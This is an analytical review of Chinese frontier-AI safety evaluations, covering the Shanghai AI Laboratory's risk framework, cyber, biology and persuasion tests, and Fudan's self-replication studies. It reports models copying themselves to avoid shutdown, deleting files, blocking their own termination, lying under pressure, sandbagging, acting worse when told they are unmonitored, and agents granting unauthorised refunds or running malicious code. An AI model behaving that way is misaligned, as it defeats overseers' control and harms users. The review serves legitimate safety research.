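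More precise thresholds would help outsiders notice when a developer ignored them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's code of practice calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk its signatories identify. Outcomes such as a successful attack on public infrastructure don't meet that standard until someone specifies which test results count as evidence of them. But a numerical limit can mislead, because it may rest on a test that has become too easy for current models or that evaluators ran badly. Developers could reasonably compromise by committing in advance to test results that trigger an outside review, while leaving the final placement to judgement.

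Loose thresholds are also found outside China. Bengio and colleagues found that the voluntary frameworks of frontier developers differ in how they define risk levels, how often they test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. The Shanghai framework has the further weakness that an institute wrote it for other organisations to use. If a company violates a policy it published itself, critics can at least accuse it of breaking a promise.

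The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI recommend testing for extreme-risk capabilities before release, but neither can require other developers to do so. Outside accounts sometimes overstate the framework's force. For example, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the two organisations as requiring these tests.

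There is little evidence that developers adopted the framework in its first year. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers including Zhipu promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after version 1.0 came out, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed frameworks for five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve developers with published policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China.

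The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, makes a stronger claim on his academic web page, describing the technical report by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" without naming any. Institutions that study or test AI could well have borrowed its methods, but that wouldn't mean a developer had agreed to stop at a red line.

Z.AI has come closest to adopting the thresholds. Its staff helped write the open-weight framework, and the GLM-5.3 release shows that it was willing to delay publishing weights for safety reasons. But that release came before the framework was published, and the framework does not commit Z.AI to applying it to future models. The laboratory could set an example by applying the thresholds to the large models it trains, but all 18 models in its 2025 tests came from other developers.

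## What have the Shanghai laboratory's tests of misuse risks found?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks, make biological or chemical weapons, and manipulate opinion. The zones it assigned in July 2025 were green for cyberattacks, mostly yellow for persuasion, and possibly yellow for biology and chemistry. It based these zones on the tests in version 1.0 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025.

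Version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, covers 13 newer models available by 31 January 2026. It updates five of the seven risk areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The laboratory's biology and chemistry results were not updated and still describe models from mid-2025. The overview table drops version 1.0's column of risk zones, which makes it harder to tell what the new scores mean for a developer. Newer models have since superseded those tested in either version. Zhipu, for example, has moved from the tested GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.3.

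### Capture-the-flag tasks

The laboratory's first cyber test, CyBench, came from another research group. The test has 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, in fields such as cryptography and web security. Each model got a Linux computer with hacking tools and internet access. The laboratory ran the tasks on Inspect, open-source evaluation software from UK AISI. Each model had one run at each task and could exchange up to 30 messages and submit up to three answers per run.

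DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, solving 25 per cent of the 40 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models from Anthropic each solved 22.5 per cent. That is a difference of one task, so a second run could easily have reversed the order. With so few tasks, a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

CyBench has no human success rate, but competition records show how long the fastest person or team took on each task. Nearly all the tasks that models solved had taken them less than 11 minutes, and the exceptions had taken 42 and 132 minutes. Models also rarely recovered from mistakes, since 83 of their 90 successes came with the first answer they submitted.

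The laboratory proposed a yellow line at 40 per cent of tasks solved, well above any model's score. But it said it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed its yellow lines for cyber offence, and it recommended extra protection for models near those lines. This caution is reasonable because 30 messages is a tight limit for a hard task, and more messages or repeated runs would probably have raised the scores.

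Version 1.0 also includes four borrowed quizzes on computer security. Their results show that factual knowledge is a poor guide to practical skill. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model answered 83 per cent of the questions in one quiz correctly but solved no CyBench tasks.

### PACEbench

PACEbench is the laboratory's test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The laboratory developed the published version with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that capture-the-flag tests usually tell the model which computer has a weakness, which a real attacker has to find out.

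The benchmark had 15 scenarios in July 2025 and grew to 32 environments by October. They fall into four groups:

- **Single:** 17 tasks with one computer that has one publicly known flaw.
- **Mixed:** seven tasks with several computers, most of which include secure machines as distractions.
- **Chained:** five tasks in which the model must break into one computer to reach the next.
- **Defended:** three tasks in which an up-to-date firewall filters the traffic to a vulnerable website.

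To succeed, the model must retrieve a randomly generated piece of text from the target, so it cannot get credit by claiming to have broken in. It has five attempts at each task. The overall score weights the single and defended groups at 20 per cent each and the mixed and chained groups at 30 per cent each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score is therefore 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.335.

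For the single tasks, Liu and colleagues use as a human baseline the success rates of security practitioners on online training platforms, which range from 30 to 86 per cent. These rates are useful for ranking tasks by difficulty, but they are a weaker baseline than a controlled trial would provide because platform users choose which tasks to try.

Version 1.5 gives PACEbench scores for ten of its 13 models:

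| Model | Developer | Weights | Single | Mixed | Chained | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | Anthropic | Closed | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Closed | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | Closed | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | Closed | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
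| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | Open | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google | Closed | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | Open | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | Open | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | Moonshot | Open | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | Closed | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
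| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | Alibaba | Open | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hunyuan-A13B | Tencent | Open | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | Open | – | – | – | – | – |

Models did much worse once they had to work out which computers were vulnerable. According to the laboratory, many wasted their attempts on secure machines. No model completed a full chain of attacks, and those that broke into the first computer stalled when they had to move on to the next. The low scores on the chained tasks must include partial credit, since five all-or-nothing tasks could only produce multiples of 0.2.

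The laboratory's text and table give different results for the firewalls. In the text, no model got past any of them, but in the table three models score 0.333, equivalent to beating one firewall out of three, and their overall scores include it. The difference matters because Liu and colleagues had described success against any of these firewalls as a critical leap in capability. The text may be left over from earlier work, since the conclusions of the cyber chapter still refer to seven models, the number in the October paper. Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether three models beat a modern firewall or the table is wrong.

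The scores also depend on the agent software that connects a model to its tools. Liu and colleagues built their own agent, which divides an attack into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, it scored 65 per cent higher than CAI, an existing open-source agent, and processed 28 per cent more text. Yet the method section of version 1.5 lists CAI as the agent for the newer models.

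Nobody has tested whether the same gap holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but if it did, the model's score would rise from 0.335 to about 0.55. In July 2025 the laboratory proposed a yellow line of 0.5 for the smaller version of PACEbench. That threshold does not transfer directly, but the example shows that the choice of agent could change a model's zone.

Very low scores also need careful interpretation, because they may reflect problems that a determined attacker could work around. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.133 on the July 2025 version and zero in October. Liu and colleagues suggest that open-weight models did badly partly because they ran out of room to keep track of long tasks and because their safety training interfered. Similar problems may explain why Grok-4 scored below every smaller model in the table.

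The test has also become harder, so the lower scores since July 2025 don't show that models have become safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.417 on the original 15 scenarios and 0.241 on the harder set of 32. Even the 2026 results are now a poor guide to what frontier models can do, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after version 1.5 came out.

### Using attackers to improve defences

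The laboratory has also developed a method called RvB (Red Team vs. Blue Team), which uses AI agents to find and repair software weaknesses. One agent attacks a test copy of a web service and reports which code let it in and why. A second agent uses the report to write a repair. The system then checks whether the attack still works and whether the service still runs, and the next round begins. The models receive no further training, so any improvement is in the software they repair.

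An automated defender can stop an attack by deleting the feature that the attacker used. The laboratory therefore counts a repair as successful only if the attack fails and the service still works. If attacks fail in 90 of 100 cases, but the repair breaks the service in 60 of those 90, the laboratory counts 30 successes.

After five rounds, RvB repaired 90 per cent of the test cases without breaking anything. The laboratory compared it with a group of agents that cooperated instead of competing, whose repairs broke the service in up to 60 per cent of cases. RvB also processed over 18 per cent less text, because the defender learned from the attacker's report where to look.

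This is promising evidence that an attacking agent can help a defending one write better repairs. It does not show that the repaired software is secure, because the test covers only flaws that the attacker found. Both agents used the same underlying model, so the defender may have missed the same kinds of flaws as the attacker.

### Biological and chemical knowledge

The laboratory borrowed all its biological and chemical tests from other research groups. Five of the tests with a human comparison are:

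| Test | Task | Experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | Find a serious error planted in a laboratory procedure | 38.4% | 45.1% (o4-mini) |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right fix for a failed procedure | 79.0% | 76.9% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Cloning Scenarios | Answer hard questions about copying and joining DNA | 60.0% | 45.5% (three models) |
| WMDP-Biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini) |
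| WMDP-Chemistry | Answer multiple-choice questions on chemical weapons and explosives | 43.3% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The laboratory also used three question sets, developed elsewhere, on finding information in papers, supplements and databases. Experts scored between 70 and 85 per cent on these, while no model reached 43 per cent. The test designers expected models to use search tools, but the laboratory gave them none, so the low scores probably understate what a model could do in ordinary use.

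BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA are the tests most relevant to practical work, because they involve fixing failed experiments, which a novice would struggle to do alone. The format of the test makes a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the experts when it could choose from a list of answers, but it found only 20.9 per cent of the planted errors in BioLP-Bench, where it had to identify the problem itself. Neither test involves a person carrying out an experiment, so they cannot show whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory.

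Every model beat the experts on the WMDP quiz, including a small Qwen model that scored 73.5 per cent in biology, but this is weak evidence that a model would help someone build a weapon. The expert scores come from only two people in each subject, who worked without reference material. The laboratory also cites earlier studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet alone, even though GPT-4 could answer 60 to 75 per cent of the WMDP questions.

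The refusal tests point more directly to weak safeguards. On SOSBench, a set of hazardous requests developed elsewhere, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6 per cent of the biological requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8 per cent. On another set of harmful chemistry questions, most models refused fewer than one in five. But refusal rates depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2 per cent of that chemistry set and 75.4 per cent of the chemical requests in SOSBench, so neither figure alone shows how safe it is.

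The proposed yellow line for laboratory troubleshooting is the experts' average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, 41.3 per cent. A model crosses it by making fewer errors. The best performer, o4-mini, had an average error rate of about 45 per cent. The laboratory acknowledged that it had put little effort into elicitation, and that models might already have crossed the line if it had put in more.

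Most models did cross the proposed thresholds for hazardous knowledge. The thresholds apply to scores that combine quiz results with refusal rates, and refusals make up half of the biology score. A combined score is a reasonable way to judge a hosted service but not an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. Separate thresholds for knowledge and safeguards would show the danger more clearly.

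The laboratory cautiously concluded that most models might be in the yellow zone, and its tests can support about that much. It ran no uplift study with human participants and had no access to more hazardous private question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test. It also tested Claude 4 Sonnet but not the more powerful Claude 4 Opus, for which Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards because of its biological abilities.

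### Persuading people and other models

The laboratory's largest experiment with people tested persuasion. Each of the 8,913 participants talked with a model about three of nine topics, which included self-driving cars, nuclear energy and the use of AI in court decisions. For each topic, they rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, had a conversation of more than five turns, and rated their agreement again. The model presented itself as a helpful assistant but had instructions to move them towards the opposite view.

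The opinion shift is the number of points by which a person moves in the intended direction. A move from 3 to 6 is a shift of 3 when the aim is to raise the score. When the aim is to lower it, a move from 8 to 5 is also a shift of 3, and a move from 8 to 9 is a shift of −1. The laboratory counts any positive shift as successful persuasion, so a person who moves from 2 to 3 counts as persuaded despite still disagreeing strongly.

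Success rates for the nine models with published results ranged from 41.1 per cent for Qwen-2.5-72B to 63.1 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. The average shift was about two points. People moved the other way in about 28 per cent of conversations with the Qwen model and 15 per cent with Claude. These rates are lower than the success rates, which suggests that the conversations influenced people.

It is hard to say how much of the influence came from the models' persuasive skill, because the laboratory describes no comparison group that talked to a person or read neutral information. People who start near one end of the scale also have more room to move towards the middle, which could produce some positive shifts without any persuasion. The second rating came straight after the conversation, so the experiment does not show whether the new opinions lasted.

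The laboratory set its yellow line at a success rate of 60 per cent, and only Claude 4 Sonnet crossed it in tests with human participants. The decision to place most models in the yellow zone therefore seems to depend heavily on a second set of experiments, in which models tried to persuade o4-mini, which played a voter with starting opinions drawn from the human results. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 93.7 per cent of these conversations.

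On average, models persuaded o4-mini 76 per cent of the time and persuaded people 51 per cent of the time. The laboratory concluded that models are easier to persuade than people and cannot directly stand in for them. Its yellow-zone ratings are weak evidence that most of the models could manipulate the public, though they may be a sensible precaution.

Version 1.5 repeated only the model-to-model tests, using the same ten models tested on PACEbench. Success rates in the opinion test ranged from 82.2 to 98.8 per cent, and the largest average shift rose from 3.36 points in 2025 to 5.21. The laboratory concluded that newer reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier ones. This claim has less support from a second test, which uses votes for or against topics from OpenAI's public collection of evaluations. The best success rate in that test was 94.4 per cent, slightly below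 the 97.2 per cent that a small Alibaba model had reached in 2025.

The laboratory also reported that training a model to resist persuasion by other models reduced its opinion shifts by up to 62.36 per cent. No people took part in the test, and the result does not show that the training made models less manipulative or protected people from them.

The laboratory trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 9,566 records of human behaviour, to which GPT-4o had added reasoning and personality descriptions. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for keeping its position in an argument. Eight other models argued against its position before and after this training. The average shift in its position fell from 3.56 points to 1.34, a reduction of 62.36 per cent. However, the eight individual results before training average 3.33, which would make the reduction about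 60 per cent. For the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, the reported reduction was 48.94 per cent.

Such resistance could be useful where AI agents negotiate with one another or handle messages from strangers. However, a model that resists manipulation might also resist a correct argument. The laboratory checked that the training had not harmed the models' general abilities, using benchmarks such as a coding test and advanced science questions, but these do not measure whether a model still changes its answer when given a good reason.

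## How do Chinese researchers test for loss of control?

Chinese researchers test for loss of control mainly by giving a model a computer to operate, or a reason to mislead someone, and recording what it does. The best-known work is Fudan University's testing of self-replication. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested a wider range of behaviour, including deception, self-replication, collusion and changes in agents over time.

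### Fudan's self-replication studies

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Each model ran inside agent software that let it send commands to a computer, read the results and plan its next steps. The researchers told each model to create a running copy of itself on the same device, then did not intervene. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

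In these studies, a replication counted only if the copy ran both parts of the system, the program running the model and the program running the agent, and could continue without the original. Neither model refused the task in any trial. Some failures were basic, such as starting a dummy server in place of the model. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program running its own model, which seems inconsistent with a drive to survive.

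The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 open-weight models from companies including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It excluded closed models because a copy of an agent built on one would still depend on the developer's servers.

This time the agent had to copy itself into a separate container, a walled-off environment that works like another computer. It had to log in to obtain the container, transfer the model and code, and start the model and the agent program. The researchers supplied the log-in details and computing power. They also left some required software off the installation list to see whether the agent would notice and install it. Each model had ten trials of up to 40 minutes or two hours, depending on its size. A tester confirmed each success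 by sending the copy a greeting and checking that it replied.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The paper gives the number as nine in some places, probably because the researchers added models after an earlier draft. Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 per cent.

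Models with higher general ability were more successful at replicating themselves. The correlation between success and a model's average score on LiveBench, a public set of general tests, was 0.69, and no model that scored below about 39 replicated.

Pan and colleagues also put Qwen2.5-72B in three more alarming situations, though they reported successful examples rather than success rates. In one, the agent read a notice that its version would be shut down for an upgrade, and it copied itself to another server. They describe this as escape without explicit instructions. Nobody told the agent to copy itself, but the notice gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the shutdown. The agent's task was to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade, and making a copy is a fairly obvious way to do that. In another situation, the agent deleted files on the target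 machine to make room for its copy. In the third, the researchers told the agent to prevent its own process from being stopped, and it did so in a single run.

### What does a successful copy prove?

The main objection to the Fudan studies is that copying a system onto a machine you already control falls far short of surviving in the world. In a fuller version of the threat that METR described in 2023, an agent earns money through work or crime, buys computing power, installs and improves itself there, and changes its approach when a strategy fails. The Fudan experiments tested only the installation step, and nobody tried to find or stop the copies.

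The task was also easier than building a system from scratch. The agent's own folder contained scripts for starting the model, so it had to find the right script, run it and fix any problems. This takes technical skill but is close to ordinary system administration. The models were also open-weight, so anyone could already copy them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a closed model could get its own parameters out of a developer's secured servers.

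Pan and colleagues answer part of this objection. They treat acquiring resources as a separate ability, which the 2024 paper leaves to future work. They also argue that users increasingly give agents access to other devices, and that an agent may come across login details. A malicious person could supply everything an agent needs. In these cases, the agent would not have to earn money or break in before copying itself.

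They also argue that if weaker models can complete the whole replication process, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have failed to draw out what their own models could do. Both companies had tested more capable models on parts of the process and reported little risk. The argument is plausible, but the tasks were not equally hard. One OpenAI task asked the model to write a server that checked users' identities through the Bitcoin network, which is harder than restarting a system from existing scripts.

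The studies are therefore good evidence that by late 2024 some open-weight models could install and run a copy of themselves, but weak evidence for the claim in the first paper's title. At the time, OpenAI's critical level for replication required a model to survive profitably in the wild with minimal human instruction, and no Fudan experiment tested that. The results are still a useful warning because they suggest that installation is no longer the hard step. Evaluators would learn more by testing whether an agent can obtain computing power and keep it while others try to take it away.

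### Replication under threat of termination

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how many copies of itself an agent would make when extra copies were useful for its job. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.0, agents had to keep an online service running as demand changed. Larger models within the same family were more likely to copy themselves, and some models made far more copies than the job needed. Limiting resources reduced copying in some models, but a threat of shutdown could make them resume, even when the instructions prohibited copying.

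Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a process that kept removing running copies of a service the agent had to keep available. The agent could add copies to the existing deployment, the managed group that the process was targeting, but this worked only briefly because the process removed those too. To complete the task, the agent had to create a separate deployment.

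The laboratory measured how often an agent launched a copy, moved to a separate deployment, and went beyond three copies. It tested 21 configurations of models from its 2025 set and none of the newer models in version 1.5. These are some of the results:

| Model | Launched a copy | Moved to a separate deployment | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
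| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 configurations never moved to a separate deployment. Many kept adding copies to the shrinking one, and others created several new deployments because they failed to detect that the task was complete.

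The test's main weakness is that the behaviour it treats as dangerous is also a correct way to do the task. The agent had instructions to take appropriate measures to keep the service available, and a human engineer might well have created a new deployment too. Moving the service is evidence of competence, but it shows a loss of control only if somebody had forbidden it. The variants of the earlier experiment that prohibited copying are more informative about loss of control.

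"Replication" also means less here than at Fudan, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o run on their developers' servers. A new copy of an agent built on one of these models contains the agent software but not the model, so every copy would stop working if the developer switched the model off.

### Dishonesty under pressure

The laboratory's main honesty test was MASK, a benchmark from other researchers. Testers first ask the model a neutral question to establish what it treats as true. They then put it in a situation that encourages a false statement, and finally ask it whether its earlier statement was a lie.

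The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model's statement under pressure matches its neutral answer, excluding unclear replies. If a model answers 80 questions clearly both times and its answers match on 40 of them, it scores 50 per cent. Accuracy is scored separately, so a model that is consistently wrong can still count as honest.

In 2025 the honesty scores ranged from 45.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 93.5 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Larger models were not always more honest. Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored about 56 per cent, although the version with 405 billion scored 70.6 per cent. Extended reasoning did not reliably raise scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.0 per cent with it and 74.2 per cent without it.

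These results show that a model can give the right answer in one setting and contradict it in another. They are weaker evidence that the model intends to deceive, because a model that makes a false statement in a role may just be following the instruction to play that role.

The laboratory's yellow line of 40 per cent was also very lenient. DeepSeek-V3 stayed in the green zone even though it contradicted its neutral answer in more than half of the cases that counted.

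### Deliberate underperformance

The laboratory tested for sandbagging with 200 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge benchmark. The researchers measured a model's normal accuracy, then asked it to aim for each of eight accuracy levels between 0 and 100 per cent. They then measured how far it missed the targets below its normal accuracy. A model that aims for 20 per cent and gets 30 per cent misses by 10 points.

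A small miss is a bad sign because it means the model can control how weak it looks. DeepSeek-V3 normally answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly and missed its lower target scores by an average of 11 points. Alibaba's QwQ-32B normally answered 90 per cent correctly but missed its targets by 56 points, so it was much worse at pretending to be weak.

This tests whether a model can underperform when told to. It does not show whether the model would do so unprompted, which is the behaviour that would undermine a safety evaluation. A model could get a reassuring result just by being bad at the task.

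The laboratory's data do not support its conclusion that models better at following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging. Across the 21 configurations, the correlation between instruction-following scores and the average miss is about 0.1, whereas the claim would require a clearly negative figure. The formula for turning the results into a safety score also conflicts with the discussion. Applied as published, it makes DeepSeek-V3 the safest model, but the discussion places it near the yellow line. The formula may contain a misprint, but outsiders should not rely on the zones until the laboratory corrects or explains it.

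### How dishonesty spreads from bad training data

In version 1.5, the laboratory also studied how a model might become dishonest by accident. Earlier research had found that training a model on narrow mistakes, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

The researchers trained four open-weight models further on ordinary instructions mixed with incorrect medical answers, which made up between 1 and 50 per cent of the mixture. They then measured how much the rate of dishonesty on part of MASK rose compared with the original models.

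Dishonesty increased by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 points in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B even at 1 per cent contamination, and by more at higher levels. In related experiments with errors in mathematics, code and medicine, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. This matters to any company that adapts an open-weight model, because a few plausible mistakes are easy to miss in a large data set.

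The laboratory reported changes relative to the original models, but further training can change a model's behaviour even when the data is clean. The laboratory also trained a control group on clean data alone. Comparing the contaminated models with this group would better estimate the damage from the incorrect answers.

In a second experiment, researchers trained models on conversations rated highly by simulated users with biased preferences. These models also became more dishonest, especially when they were trained to imitate the conversations directly. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so the effect in a real product could be smaller or larger.

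### Agents that drift as they build up memory and tools

An agent that keeps records of its past work can learn bad habits from them. The laboratory calls this "misevolution", a term from earlier research by Shao and colleagues. To test for this, it gave 11 newer models 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included a history of actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each response was unsafe.

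The largest change was in customer service. Without the histories, ten models gave no unsafe responses and ByteDance's Doubao model gave them in 10 per cent of cases. With the histories, the rate rose to 90 or 100 per cent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas. In a typical failure, the model offered a refund without authorisation because similar offers had received good feedback before.

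Safety reminders in the prompt had mixed effects. One reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 per cent to zero but made no difference in customer service. Two other models' rates rose by 20 percentage points in sales, but each area had only about ten cases, so a rise of that size may mean only two more failures.

Another experiment tested how safely agents create and use tools. In 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for one task and then received a similar but more sensitive task. Between 24 and 56 per cent of the outcomes were unsafe, depending on the model. In 371 further cases, agents searched for code online and found repositories containing malicious code. They used the code in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. A safety reminder cut this rate to about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but had almost no effect on Seed-OSS-36B.

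These are serious failures, but they are weaker evidence of drift. The memory test used histories prepared to reward bad shortcuts, so its results do not show how often an agent would pick up such habits in normal work. Failing to check downloaded code is a security weakness that an agent can have from the start, so it is not necessarily a sign of drift. A stronger test would follow the same agents through many ordinary tasks and check whether their unsafe actions became more common. Relying on a single AI judge also makes the results less certain.

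### OpenClaw agents on Moltbook

The laboratory's most realistic experiment took place on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model carry out tasks on a user's computer. OpenClaw keeps an agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent can rewrite.

For 48 hours, agents built on four Chinese open-weight models read and took part in discussions. The instructions in their SOUL files initially set a low, medium or high level of caution. The agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active in rewriting its file, while agents built on weaker models tended to read posts without changing their instructions. Agents that started with a high level of caution made few changes.

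The researchers then took the file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten and gave it to all four models. They tested each model with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, a type of attack called prompt injection. The number of successful attacks fell for every model:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
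| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The laboratory cautiously concluded that agents may not become less safe when they change their own instructions on Moltbook. A likely explanation is that the agents were reading a good deal of security advice, since 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. A forum full of bad advice could make agents less safe.

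The test also covered only one rewritten file, but OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six forms, including logs and changes to program code. An agent could therefore pick up a harmful habit that this test would miss.

### Collusion

Version 1.0 included a test in which several agents worked together to commit fraud, using methods such as impersonation to get money or sensitive information from their targets. Newer models had lower safety scores, but the laboratory did not place them in a risk zone because it thought the risk could not be assessed from the capability of individual models alone.

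The focus on fraud is the main limitation for assessing loss of control. Agents that cooperate to cheat outsiders might not cooperate to evade their supervisors. Testing for evasion would require a different situation, such as one where an agent is supposed to report another agent's mistakes but could cover them up.

### How evaluation awareness affects the results

The laboratory studied evaluation awareness in 2025 by comparing models' answers to questions labelled as part of a monitored evaluation with their answers to questions labelled as part of an unmonitored deployment. Before giving the label, the researchers told the model that advancing its capabilities was central to its purpose and that safety procedures might constrain them. They used known methods for getting past safety training and counted the harmful answers.

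The label made little difference for most models, but DeepSeek-R1 was the clearest exception. In multi-turn conversations, attacks on it succeeded 13 per cent of the time under the monitored label and 35 per cent under the unmonitored one. The laboratory published the same two totals for single-turn attacks, but its results for the five types of attack average about 10 and 23 per cent, so the totals may have been copied from the wrong table. The corrected gap of about 13 points would still be the largest of any model in the single-turn test.

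In a related experiment, the laboratory asked models to judge whether their own answers were safe, again under both labels. It found no clear sign that the models manipulated these judgements to avoid restrictions.

The labels make the comparison easy to interpret, but they also remove the hardest part of the problem, since models in ordinary evaluations are not told that they are being monitored. The experiment shows that DeepSeek-R1 responds when told it is being monitored, but not how often it would infer this from the content of a test.

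This uncertainty affects some of the other results more than the rest. A working copy of an agent proves that the agent can make one, whether or not the model treated the task as an exercise. A high honesty score is less secure, because the model may have recognised a familiar type of question. Alarming behaviour can also be misleading, since an agent told to replicate itself in a nearly empty test environment may be producing the expected solution to a puzzle, which is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office.

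Researchers could reduce the problem by hiding tests among ordinary tasks and searching the models' written reasoning for references to being tested. Fudan already records its agents' plans at every step, so it could search those plans for such references.

### Which designs are original?

Fudan's main contribution was to test replication from beginning to end. METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested many of the individual steps, and Pan and colleagues borrowed their general method. The Fudan team also published a detailed account of its agent software and test environment, which makes the work easier for others to check. The most direct repeat so far is the team's own second study, which strengthens the original finding by covering many more models but cannot rule out errors in methods that the two studies share.

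The Shanghai laboratory's experiments with service agents support the broad finding that models can launch copies of themselves, but they do not confirm Fudan's success rates because they tested replication in a different way. These experiments and the Moltbook study are among the laboratory's more original designs.

The laboratory's work on deception relies more on existing research. The MASK honesty benchmark was developed elsewhere, and Concordia AI also reports honesty scores in its monitoring. The sandbagging test adapted measures from OpenAI's public collection of evaluations and added a new one. The experiment on contaminated data used a set-up that Hu and colleagues published in 2025 and applied it to newer models. Reusing existing designs makes it easier to compare Chinese results with those of other evaluators. The laboratory's own designs will be harder to judge until an independent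 team repeats the tests.

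## What have university red-teaming and academic benchmarks added?

Chinese university groups have added broad surveys of how models respond to dangerous requests, tests of agents in simulated settings, and a biology benchmark that uses scientific software to check a model's output. They have done less to measure models' dangerous capabilities directly. The broadest survey is ForesightSafety Bench, which the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in February 2026.

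### ForesightSafety Bench

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk into 20 categories and 94 narrower types, in three tiers. The first tier covers familiar harms such as privacy violations, hate speech and help with crime, along with agents that ignore human limits. The second covers robots, scientific research, social behaviour such as deception, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The third covers eight areas of use, including finance, healthcare and infrastructure.

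Catastrophic and existential risks account for seven of the 94 types:

- loss of control and power-seeking
- malicious self-replication
- goals that drift away from what people intended
- unplanned autonomy
- help with mass harm, such as chemical or biological weapons
- autonomous weapons
- loss of human agency, meaning that people rely on AI too much to decide for themselves

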